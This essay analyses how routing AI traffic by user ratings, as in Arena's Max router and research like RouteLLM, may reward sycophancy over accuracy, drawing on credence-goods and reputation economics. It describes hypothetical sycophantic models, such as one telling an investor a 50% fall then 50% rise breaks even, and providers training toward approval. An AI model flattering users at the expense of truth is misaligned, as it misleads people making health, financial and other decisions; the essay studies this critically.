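# Routing AI traffic by user ratings and the incentive for sycophancy or accuracy

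## How user ratings can steer traffic between AI models

An AI model router is a program that takes a request from a person or another piece of software, picks one of several AI models to answer it, and passes back the answer. Routers exist because models differ in price, speed and skill, and using a model suited to a hard legal question for a spelling check wastes money. The business that runs a router is an intermediary between users and providers, the companies that develop the models. Providers charge for use, so a router's rule for picking models also determines which provider gets paid.

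Some routers choose between models partly by how users rate their answers, which gives providers a reason to build models that people rate highly. More accurate models should earn better ratings, at least from users who can tell which answers are accurate, but models that flatter users may earn them too.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their own interests. Suppose a user writes that a fund fell 50% last year and rose 50% this year, and asks whether that means breaking even. A sycophantic model answers yes and praises the user for holding their nerve. A blunt one replies that a quarter of the money is gone, because 100 fell to 50 and then grew only to 75. A user who does the sum will prefer the blunt answer, but one who doesn't may well prefer the praise and rate it higher. Ratings therefore depend heavily on detectability, the chance that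 a user notices before rating whether an answer is correct. Detectability is high for code that crashes and low for most medical or legal advice.

### What a router can optimise

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing in the strict sense from cascading. A strict router reads the request and chooses one model before any answer exists. A cascade tries a small, cheap model first and passes the request to a larger one if the answer looks inadequate. Both require someone to decide what counts as a good outcome, and the usual criteria are price, speed, results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions, usually with known answers) and users' judgement.

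For most commercial buyers, price comes first. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimated that a state-of-the-art model cost 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one in mid-2026. Two router vendors listed in the newsletter advertised savings of 20% to 30%. Availability also matters. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes an automatic setting for its Copilot assistant that chooses a model based on the complexity of the request and which models currently have capacity.

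An intermediary that routes traffic by benchmark results rewards models for answering correctly, at least on questions like those in the tests, while one that routes by user ratings rewards them for whatever makes people rate an answer highly.

### The signals users give

Users can grade an answer with stars, or only approve or disapprove of it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both ratings apply to one answer at a time, so they don't show how the user would have rated another model's answer. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) formalizes this problem with a router that learns from yes-or-no reports of satisfaction and receives them only for the model it chose. If users are content with mediocre answers, the router can't learn that another model would have pleased them more unless it sometimes tries the others.

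In a pairwise vote, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, so every vote compares them directly. But this requires the system to generate a second answer and the user to read it.

Routers can also infer dissatisfaction without asking for a rating, such as when a user retries a question, corrects the answer or switches to a different model. Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI systems that carry out tasks, also uses behaviour. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the user's next message and sorts it into one of four classes: satisfied, needs clarification, wrong answer, or wants a different approach. If the user seems dissatisfied, the router can move the conversation to a stronger model. The paper reports 98.8% accuracy for the classifier, but this measures how well it sorts messages, not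 whether the answers were right, so an investor who says thank you while wrongly believing they have broken even counts as satisfied.

Other signals depend less on opinion than user ratings do. *MARS* (2026), a paper on routing within long sessions, lists several that a working assistant could use, including accepted edits, completed tasks, checks that a workflow succeeded, and quality audits by the organisation that deploys it. For example, the way a model presents a program doesn't affect whether the program passes its tests.

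### From votes to scores

The best-known collection of pairwise votes belongs to Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the official rankings.

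Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model i has a score Ri, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, because 10 to the power −100/400 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. Equal scores give 50%. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which applies the same scale to a different contest, notes that a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 200 points to every model's score would not change the predictions.

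Arena's software calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The site first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most AI models stay fixed once released. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), written by the group that ran the site at the time, gives this as the reason for switching to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of the votes and produces more stable scores. A tie counts as half a win for each side. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* later published the ranking code, with an extension that can adjust for answer style.

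The gaps at the top of the table are now very small. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed two Google models first and second, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. By the formula, a model with a 7-point lead should win 51 votes in 100. Kimi K3, in 22nd place, had 1488 points, and the leader should beat it only about 56 times in 100.

A trait that slightly affects voters can therefore move a model far up the ranking. If a change to a model raised its share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 53%, its rating would rise by roughly 20 points. In the November table, that would have lifted the seventh-place model, rated 1503, to second. The rise would be the same whether the change was better reasoning or warmer praise, because the basic formula has no term for correctness.

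### Arena's Max router

In February 2026 Arena released Max, a router that, according to Arena, uses more than five million of its users' votes to send each prompt to the model most capable of handling it. Arena had already entered the base version in its own anonymous contests under the code name theta-hat. It came first overall with a score of 1500 and led every major category, including coding, maths and expert questions.

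A second version, code-named arcstride, also gives weight to speed. It scored 1495, five points below the first version, but began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Five points amount to less than one vote in a hundred, so the trade looks good. Arena made arcstride the default in Direct Chat, the part of the site where a user talks to a single model.

According to a help page from Arena (2026), Max at first handled only text and did not accept file uploads. Arena has since extended it to web search, image questions, front-end code, and creating and editing images. Arena reports that this later version, a router trained on votes, spread text prompts over a diverse set of models. It sent 62% of questions about images to one OpenAI model, and sending the other 38% elsewhere gained it 12 points. Routing prompt by prompt can therefore give specialist models some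 traffic, even if one provider receives most of it.

Max's first place shows that it is good at predicting what Arena's voters like, which is what it could learn from their votes, but is not evidence that its answers are right more often. Arena also ran the router on several static benchmarks for which it had not explicitly optimised, and reports results on par with the top models of the day. This is mildly reassuring, since choosing by votes did not visibly reduce accuracy on questions with checkable answers. But Max had a pool of strong models to choose from, so it was unlikely to do very badly.

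Arena is also testing this kind of routing with outside developers, through a preview of its programming interface. According to the documentation, *Routing Modes*, developers can write "auto" in place of a model's name, and Arena then picks a model from live leaderboard rankings, balancing quality against speed and cost. Later turns in the conversation go to the same model by default. The rankings can therefore determine which model serves a developer's customers, even if those customers have never visited Arena.

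### Research on routing by preference

The idea is older than Max. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on Arena votes to save money. Their router estimates the probability that a strong, expensive model would win a vote against a weak, cheap one on a given question. If that probability reaches a threshold, the question goes to the strong model, and otherwise to the weak one. Raising the threshold saves more money but risks more poor answers.

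Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 Arena contests. After they set some aside for validation and dropped very short prompts, about 65,000 comparisons among 64 models remained for training. The data were sparse, with any given pair of models meeting in fewer than 0.1% of the contests on average, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by Arena score and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They kept only the question and the identity of the winner from each contest, and discarded the answers. A router trained this way can learn which kinds of question a stronger model tends to win, but not why it wins them.

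Ong and colleagues supplemented the votes with about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers and about 120,000 comparisons judged by another AI model, GPT-4. On public benchmarks, the routers cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. Some of those benchmarks measure correctness, so the result is evidence that preference data can guide a router towards accurate answers. But the test was fairly easy in this respect, because when a strong model is compared with a weak one, the better-liked answer will often also be the more accurate one. The study did not test the harder case of two equally capable models, one of which flatters more.

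Moslem and Kelleher describe a later system, Meta-Router, whose designers consider Arena-style preference comparisons plentiful but biased, and use a smaller set of gold-standard labels to correct for the bias.

*RouterJudge*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses user preferences to rate the routers themselves. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes what appears to be the same system in full. A user submits a question and a budget. Several routers each nominate a model within that budget, and the two models with the most nominations answer. Without seeing the models' names or costs, the user picks the better answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. Each router earns one point if its nominee wins, half a point for a tie, and nothing for a loss or a "both bad" verdict. Routers whose nominee did not take part are not scored for that round.

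Lai and colleagues argue that fixed answer keys miss much of what people want. Two translations or explanations may both be sound but differ in tone and detail, and then it is reasonable to measure which one the user prefers. The argument is weaker for questions with a right answer. A router that picked the flattering reply to the investor would earn a full point if the investor liked it.

### What large intermediaries route on today

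OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models with one account, has changed its routing rule more than once in 2026. Around the middle of the year, OpenRouter's *Auto Router* relied on the firm Not Diamond and selected models based on the prompt's complexity, the type of task and the models' abilities. In August, OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* announced a rule based on customers' spending. A classifier assigned each prompt to one of about 30 types of task. The router then found the models that customers had spent the most on for that type over the past seven days, and chose among them within the customer's price band. The spending data covered more than 55 trillion tokens a week (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill).

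The August rule uses spending rather than ratings, but it is the closest example of large-scale routing by popular approval. OpenRouter tested it on benchmarks. At the default setting, the score on a set of research questions rose from 43.2% to 62.9%, while the cost nearly doubled. On MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 86.6% to 85.2% at little more than a third of the cost. Routing by spending therefore did not severely reduce accuracy on these benchmarks. But OpenRouter's customers are developers, who can often test what they buy, so their choices may be a poor guide to those of people who ask a chatbot about their health.

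By November the rule had changed again. OpenRouter says its current engine assesses eleven aspects of a request, such as its difficulty and whether speed matters. The engine then weighs that assessment against live prices, benchmark performance and whether a model already has the conversation in its cache, which makes continuing with that model cheaper. It can switch models after repeated errors or failing tests. OpenRouter's December overview describes much the same process, and neither document mentions user ratings. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter by default divides requests among them by price and reliability.

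Ratings steer little traffic between providers today. Arena is the clear example of an intermediary that routes by ratings. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 is a partial example, since the *GPT-5 system card* lists preference rates among its training signals, but the router chose only among OpenAI's own models. There seems to be no published figure for the share of traffic that ratings decide, but it is probably very small, because independent routers of every kind handle a minority of use. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that OpenRouter was processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, compared with an average of about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's own API. OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then, but without using ratings to route traffic.

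### Three channels of selection

A rule for allotting traffic among AI models creates selection pressure, which makes some model traits more common whether or not anyone intends it. User ratings can create this pressure through three channels, only one of which requires a router.

User ratings most directly affect traffic. Better-rated models receive more requests and worse-rated ones lose business, even if no provider changes anything. Routing can magnify small differences in ratings. A router that sent every prompt to the highest-scoring model would give all the traffic to a model that won 51% of the votes. Max is less extreme because it chooses a model for each prompt.

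Ratings also influence which models providers release. A provider can build several versions of a model, test them on users and release the one that does best. Arena's FAQ says providers test unreleased models on the site under code names, and that user feedback can "directly influence which models move forward". Providers pay for this information. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

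The third channel is training, in which a provider uses ratings to adjust a model to produce more of what users approved of. Arena shares conversations with providers to help them improve their models, after removing details that could identify the user. Training on approval is potentially the strongest of the three channels, because a provider choosing between finished versions has only a handful to pick from, while training makes a very large number of small adjustments and may produce a form of flattery that nobody designed. A provider can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own app, so the small share of traffic that ratings steer between providers doesn't limit how much ratings can shape the models.

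## What economic theory predicts when ratings decide who gets the traffic

Ratings reward accuracy only as far as users can recognise it. Economists have studied the same problem in markets for repairs, medicine and news, and have worked out when buyers' opinions keep sellers honest and when they push sellers to please buyers instead.

### What users can check before they rate

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good before they pay, but learn the quality of an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

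Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families are harder to persuade to have surgery, though they may also be healthier.

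Code is mostly an experience good, because users can run it and see whether it fails. It is also partly a credence good, because a program can pass every test its user thinks of and still leave passwords exposed. Medical, financial and legal advice are credence goods for most people, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats AI systems that give such advice as suppliers in credence goods markets. Feedback on an essay is a mixture, because the writer sees at once whether the comments are clear and kind, may learn from a teacher's mark a week later whether they were sound, and will probably never know whether different comments would have helped more.

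Wine is an experience good only if reviewers drink it before rating it. Similarly, users who vote between two programs without running either can judge only how they look. The intermediary therefore partly controls how well users can detect quality, by choosing when to ask for ratings.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can still keep experts who sell credence goods honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike, a customer who gets a diagnosis must be in effect committed to having the same expert do the work, and the customer must be able either to verify which treatment they received or to hold the expert liable for one that was too cheap to work. When customers can verify the treatment, prices settle where experts make the same profit on each treatment, so a mechanic, for example, has no reason to lie about whether a car needs a small repair or a large one.

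Ratings can undo that remedy. If the blunt answer to the investor in the earlier example (down 50%, then up 50%) gets a lower rating than the flattering one, and higher ratings bring more traffic, the two answers no longer earn the provider the same profit.

### A small model of the provider's choice

The following model is only an illustration. A provider has one unit of effort to divide between accuracy, a, and agreeableness, 1 − a. Its average rating is

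rating = p·v·√a + g·√(1 − a)

where p is detectability, v is how much users reward an answer they know to be correct, and g is how much they reward a pleasant one. The square roots stand for diminishing returns, so the first week spent on fact-checking or on charm achieves more than the fiftieth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the split with the highest rating:

a/(1 − a) = (p·v/g)²

Suppose users care four times as much about known correctness as about pleasantness, with v = 2 and g = 0.5.

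| Detectability p | Best share of effort for accuracy | Rating at that split | Rating if all effort goes to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The users' values are the same in every row, but when users notice correctness only one time in ten, the provider does best by putting 86% of its effort into pleasing them. The last column shows that a provider ignoring agreeableness would lose almost nothing where users can check everything, but well over half its rating where they can check little. The exact numbers depend on the square roots. Some agreeableness also helps users, since a frightened patient may need a gentle explanation as well as a correct one.

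In this model, a router that reacts more sharply to ratings doesn't by itself make matters worse. A provider that wants only traffic chooses the split with the highest rating, whether an extra point brings 1% more traffic or 50% more.

Sharpness starts to matter once the provider has other reasons to value accuracy, such as fear of lawsuits, professional pride, or business customers who run their own tests. Let s be the income that a point of rating brings, and let those other reasons be worth k·√a. The best split is then

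a/(1 − a) = ((p·v + k/s)/g)²

With p = 0.1 and k = 0.4, the share of effort going to accuracy is 0.59 when s = 1 and 0.26 when s = 4, and it approaches 0.14 as s grows. The provider still cares about accuracy just as much, but the incentive created by the router outweighs that concern.

This result depends on effort being fixed. If providers can hire more people when traffic becomes more valuable, sharper routing could increase spending on both qualities, and answers could become more accurate even if accuracy's share of the budget fell. But more spending can't resolve some conflicts, because a model can't correct the investor's arithmetic and also confirm that the investor broke even.

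### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the general theory of workers who divide their attention between tasks their employer can measure and tasks it can't. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

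In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if nobody can measure the higher skills, the best bonus for test scores is proportional to

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic and on higher skills. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly work on the higher skills becomes more costly. The bonus should shrink, possibly to zero or below, if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and grow if they help each other (C₁₂ is negative). For an AI model, the right bonus therefore depends largely on whether the work that makes the model likeable also helps to make it accurate. Clear explanation probably does both, but reluctance to contradict people does not.

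Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care. The job is worthless if the contractor takes no care. They prove that the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Any bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to the deadline. Their proof assumes that the tasks compete for one pool of attention and that the contractor will do some decent work without a bonus. The second assumption may fail for an AI provider with no commercial or legal reason to be accurate.

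A router has to send each request somewhere, so it cannot offer every provider a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent is to ignore ratings where detectability is low and allocate those requests by price, benchmark results or expert audits. Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with stronger incentives for the first. For a router, that would mean ranking providers by ratings for code, for example, and by something else for medicine, instead of using one overall ranking.

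### Selection without intent

Flattery can spread even if no provider tries to please anyone. Suppose two models start with equal traffic, but one has slightly better ratings. Each time the router updates, that edge multiplies the ratio of its traffic to its rival's by e^0.05, or about 1.05. After 20 updates, the better-rated model has 73% of the traffic. After 40, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, and the split is 88% to 12%.

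The replicator equation, from the study of evolution, works the same way. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) uses it to model marketplace sellers who gradually copy their more successful rivals.

The calculation assumes that the advantage compounds. A router that applied the same advantage only once would leave the split at 51% to 49%. Compounding is more likely if the router shifts traffic towards whatever did well in the last round, or if providers copy the leader. Arena's Max, which predicts the preferred model for each prompt, does not necessarily compound the advantage.

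Differences in ratings between chatbots can be very small. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, put satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, with heavily overlapping margins of error. Gaps this small may be noise. But even a slight preference for warmth adds up over many rounds if it is steady, because noise that varies from round to round largely cancels out.

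Selection can favour either the accurate model or the agreeable one, again depending on detectability. Suppose one model always puts 90% of its effort into accuracy and another always puts in 50%. By the rating formula above, the first gains traffic from the second when p is above about 0.40 and loses traffic to it when p is lower.

### Why people who want the truth may still reward agreement

So far the argument has assumed that users like pleasant answers. But raters can favour agreement even if they want nothing except the truth.

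*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms in which supervisors judge workers subjectively. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design setting. The harder an employee works, the better the employee's estimate of that number. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn more, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages work, because a good estimate of the truth is also a good guess at what the boss thinks. But an employee who gets a hint of the boss's opinion will earn more by shading the report towards it.

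Chatbot users often give such hints. An investor who asks "so I've broken even, right?" has revealed the answer they expect, and if they can't check the reply, they can only compare it with that belief. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to drop incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. This argument applies only when the truth is hidden from the rater, so it doesn't apply to an investor who checks the account balance before rating.

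Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found a similar incentive for newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers don't know which papers are reliable, so they treat a surprising report as a sign that the paper is unreliable. Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Spin Cycle*, explains that a paper concerned about its reputation for accuracy will hesitate to print evidence against its readers' beliefs, even when it thinks the evidence is true.

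A made-up example shows that the reader's reasoning is sound. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a model is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is good rises from 50% to 60% if it confirms the claim and falls to 34% if it contradicts it. The user will therefore rate the model higher if it agrees, even without wanting flattery or making a logical error.

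Suppose the claim then turns out to be false. The user should now put the chance that the model is good at 64% if it contradicted them and at only 17% if it agreed. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expected bias to depend on how soon the facts emerge. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) reports that they predicted more slant in coverage of foreign wars and less in weather forecasts and sports scores. By analogy, AI answers about careers and relationships should be more sycophantic than answers about code. But late feedback helps only if it reaches the router. A user who learns the truth a month later may switch to another model, but their earlier thumbs-up remains in the data.

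Reputation can also distort honest advice for reasons that have little to do with flattery. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki describe a mechanic who can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. Customers see what the mechanic did to earlier cars, but not what those cars needed. Some mechanics are crooks who always replace the engine, so an honest mechanic who replaces one looks a little more like a crook. To protect their reputation, honest mechanics start giving tune-ups to cars that need new engines. Customers foresee this and stay away, and trade can collapse even if nearly all mechanics are honest.

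The comparable AI answer is an unwelcome warning, such as advice to go to hospital tonight. If users associate such warnings with over-cautious models, a well-meaning provider may train its model to give fewer of them, including some that users need. Ely and Välimäki's result depends on each customer coming only once, and they found that mechanics and customers can avoid the loss when both have long-term interests at stake. A router that may pick a different model for every request makes it harder for users and providers to build a long-term relationship.

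In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who shares the client's interests, except that the adviser does not value what the client would gain by rejecting every proposal. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the client, the adviser leans towards options that look better, even when another option would be better for both of them. For an AI provider, rejection could mean that the user asks a different model, which a router makes very easy.

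### When competition rewards accuracy

The opposing case starts from the observation that sellers who cheat lose future business. In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis gives an example where a buyer pays $15 for an item they value at $25, and shipping costs the seller $5. The seller earns $10 by sending the item and $15 by taking the money and sending nothing. If they trade only once, a selfish seller cheats, so the buyer should pay only if the chance that the seller is honest is at least 60%.

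Now suppose they trade for two months in a row. A seller who cheats in the first month gets $15 and loses the customer, while one who behaves well gets $10 and can still cheat in the second month for $15. Behaving well at first is worthwhile if a dollar next month is worth at least a third of a dollar to the seller today. Most businesses are more patient than that, and adding more months strengthens the incentive to behave well.

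Tadelis assumes that the buyer always notices a missing parcel. If we instead suppose that the buyer notices cheating only with probability d, good behaviour pays when d times the value of next month's dollar is at least one third. A seller who values next month's dollar at 90 cents then stays honest if d is at least 0.37. If buyers notice only a quarter of the time, cheating pays even for a seller who values next month's dollar at a full dollar.

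Ratings can sustain a market without legal protection when buyers can judge some of what they bought. Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, collected 572,266 reviews of 1,482 vendors on Agora, an illegal online marketplace. Established sellers with high ratings charged 20% more than established sellers with low ratings, and the low-rated ones were more likely to leave. Janetos and Tilly estimate that the market would have collapsed without ratings. Drug buyers can judge at least some of what they bought by using it, so this is stronger evidence about ratings of AI-written code, which users can run, than about ratings of AI medical advice.

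The value of a single transaction also matters. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms in a single online market*, analysed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. Sellers with strong reputations tended to describe the condition of cheap cards themselves, while expensive cards more often carried a certificate from an independent grader. In their model, reputation keeps sellers honest only up to a certain item value, above which a seller gains more from one lie than they lose from the damage to their reputation. This limit is higher for sellers with better reputations. The model assumes that buyers discover false claims. Similarly, an AI provider's reputation may be enough to keep it honest about recipes but not about tax advice, which would need an outside check.

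Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can serve users well even if every provider's goals differ from theirs. In their setup, a user named Alice must choose an action without knowing all the facts. Several AI providers know more than she does, and each wants to steer her choice. The providers first fix how their models will converse. Alice then evaluates the models and uses only the one that serves her best.

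The argument requires that some weighted average of the providers' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to Alice's own. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its maker's drugs. One company's gain is another's loss, so averaging across the companies cancels the biases and leaves only the goal of good treatment.

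Given this condition, Alice does almost as well in any equilibrium (a situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own model) as she would with a perfectly aligned model. If the weighted average of the providers' goals differs from her own by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε. To prove this by contradiction, suppose she lost more. Any provider could then win her business by offering the perfectly aligned model, so if none does, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one that model would produce. The present outcome must then also score at least as high on the weighted average of their goals. Since that average is within ε of Alice's own score for each outcome, she can't be losing more than 2ε.

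Collina and colleagues also ran simulations with up to six providers, and Alice usually gained significantly when she went from one provider to two. In a separate test of the averaging condition, they had a language model rate films under 100 differently worded prompts. They compared the results with average human ratings, and the best weighted combination of the model's ratings had about 75% less squared error than the ratings from the best single prompt.

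Sycophancy is a difficult case for this argument because providers may all share the same bias. If each drug company favours its own product, the biases cancel, but if every provider gains from telling Alice what she wants to hear, any average of their goals includes that aim. Competition could still help if providers wanted only her business and she chose the AI model that served her best. Collina and colleagues assume she can make that choice, and acknowledge that they rely on her drawing correct conclusions from what the AI models tell her. A thumbs-up given ten seconds after reading an answer is a much weaker basis for choosing.

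In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi consider many users with different goals. When providers can tailor a model to each user, competition still gives everyone close to the benchmark result under a fairly weak condition. When each provider must offer every user the same model, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing useful from the models, because a provider may withhold information that would help some users act against its interests. This favours personalised models, but a provider that personalises its model also learns what each user hopes to hear, and the proof again assumes that users choose well.

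Users can make better choices by comparing sources. An investor who gets "yes, you broke even" from one model and "no, you are down 25%" from another has a reason to check the math. Pairwise voting may therefore make errors easier to detect, while a router that returns a single answer prevents this comparison. But comparing helps only if the answers differ. When a whole audience shares a mistaken belief and enjoys seeing it confirmed, a second newspaper can win readers by confirming it too.

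Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) reviewed the economic case for competition in news markets. According to Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media*, competition can correct distortions that governments or news companies introduce, but it is less clear that it can correct those that consumers demand. Sycophancy is largely a distortion that consumers demand, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) raises the question of whether supply and demand in the AI industry will make it more common.

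Making answers easier to check should increase accuracy, but users won't necessarily keep the benefit. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who sets prices and then recommends a treatment, which the customer can pay to verify. Customers do best when verification has an intermediate cost. They gain nothing when it is prohibitively expensive, because they wastefully reject recommendations, or when it is free, because the expert captures the whole benefit through prices.

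### What the intermediary gains from lenient ratings

An intermediary could respond by asking for ratings later, paying for audits or ignoring votes on medical questions, but whether it wants to depends on how it earns money.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin model a platform that takes a commission on every sale. Good sellers deliver and bad ones don't. The platform labels each seller "good" or "bad", with some errors, and buyers decide whether to buy after seeing the label. Let α be the share of good sellers who get the "good" label and β the share of bad sellers who get it. In the long run, the share of good sellers among those active is

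(1 − β) / (r(1 − α) + 1 − β)

where r, which is below 1, is what an honest sale is worth to the buyer and to the seller, before commission. A buyer whom a bad seller cheats loses 1.

The platform's revenue rises with α because good sellers stay and sell more. As long as some good sellers get the wrong label, revenue also rises with β, because mislabelled bad sellers make sales and pay commission. With r = 0.85 and α = 0.9, raising the share of bad sellers that the platform mislabels from 10% to 40% lowers the share of good sellers only from 91% to 88%. The platform gains from this leniency only up to a limit. At a high commission of 0.72, trust collapses and revenue drops to zero once β passes about 0.42.

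Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that if accuracy costs money, the platform has little reason to improve it, and may even profit from spending money to blur its labels. The exception is a platform that can set its own commission, perhaps because sellers have few alternatives. It may earn most by investing in accurate ratings and charging more, since good sellers on thin margins will stay only if buyers can recognise them.

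A router that takes a percentage of what users spend likewise earns as much from a wrong answer that satisfies the user as from a right one, and loses only if users eventually stop trusting it. It may benefit from vague ratings too, because a ranking that makes every model look good doesn't discourage anyone from asking another question. An intermediary that also sells services to the providers it ranks, as Arena does, has another reason not to offend them. Tadelis is more optimistic, arguing that platforms benefit from informative feedback because it keeps strangers trading. The disagreement is partly about how easily users can detect a problem, since people who receive subtly wrong advice may stay for years, while buyers who receive an empty box soon leave the site.

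The intermediary's interests can also conflict with the user's over cost. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a company that routes a user's requests between its own standard model and a slower reasoning model. In some cases the company gains by deliberately slowing its answers, because this lowers its costs at the user's expense. Ratings should offer some protection against this, since anyone can notice a slow answer, but much less against a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model that makes subtle mistakes. Companies keep their routing rules hidden, so the user may not know which model answered or whether a better one was available.

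## Why marketplace ratings rise and tell buyers less

Online marketplaces have relied on ratings since the 1990s, and their records show that ratings influence both buyers and sellers. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tracked eBay sellers over time. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster but had much less effect. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and they received more negative ratings than usual just before quitting, perhaps because a seller about to leave has little reason to behave well.

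Whatever provoked the complaint might also have driven buyers away, so these figures alone don't prove that the rating mattered. In an experiment Tadelis describes, researchers avoided this problem by selling identical collectors' postcards from an established eBay account and from new ones. They estimated that buyers would pay 8% more to a seller with 2,000 positive ratings and one negative than to a seller with ten positive ratings. Ratings also seem to make sellers try harder. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which sellers had used to punish complaints. Buyers became more satisfied, but sellers left at the same rate as before, so buyers were probably more satisfied because existing sellers improved.

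Ratings are better at exposing dishonest sellers than at ranking honest ones. In another study that Tadelis reviews, Jin and Kato bought baseball cards on eBay and had professional graders examine them. Highly rated sellers were less likely to send a counterfeit or fail to deliver, but among sellers who sent authentic cards, those with higher ratings did not send better ones. A router choosing between leading AI models has the harder task of ranking options that are all fairly good.

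### How ratings rose on oDesk

Between 2011 and 2014, the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive ratings, although buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings. Even a seller with 98% positive ratings was in the bottom tenth.

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied several years of ratings from oDesk, a site where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they found data, including a home-rental site and a competing freelance site.

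To test whether ratings rose because freelancers got better, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside the stars as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then ran it on later reviews. By the early standards, the average should have risen from 3.96 to 4.25, but it reached 4.86. Lower standards therefore accounted for about 68% of the rise. When they used a program trained on a larger set of later reviews, the estimate was 57%.

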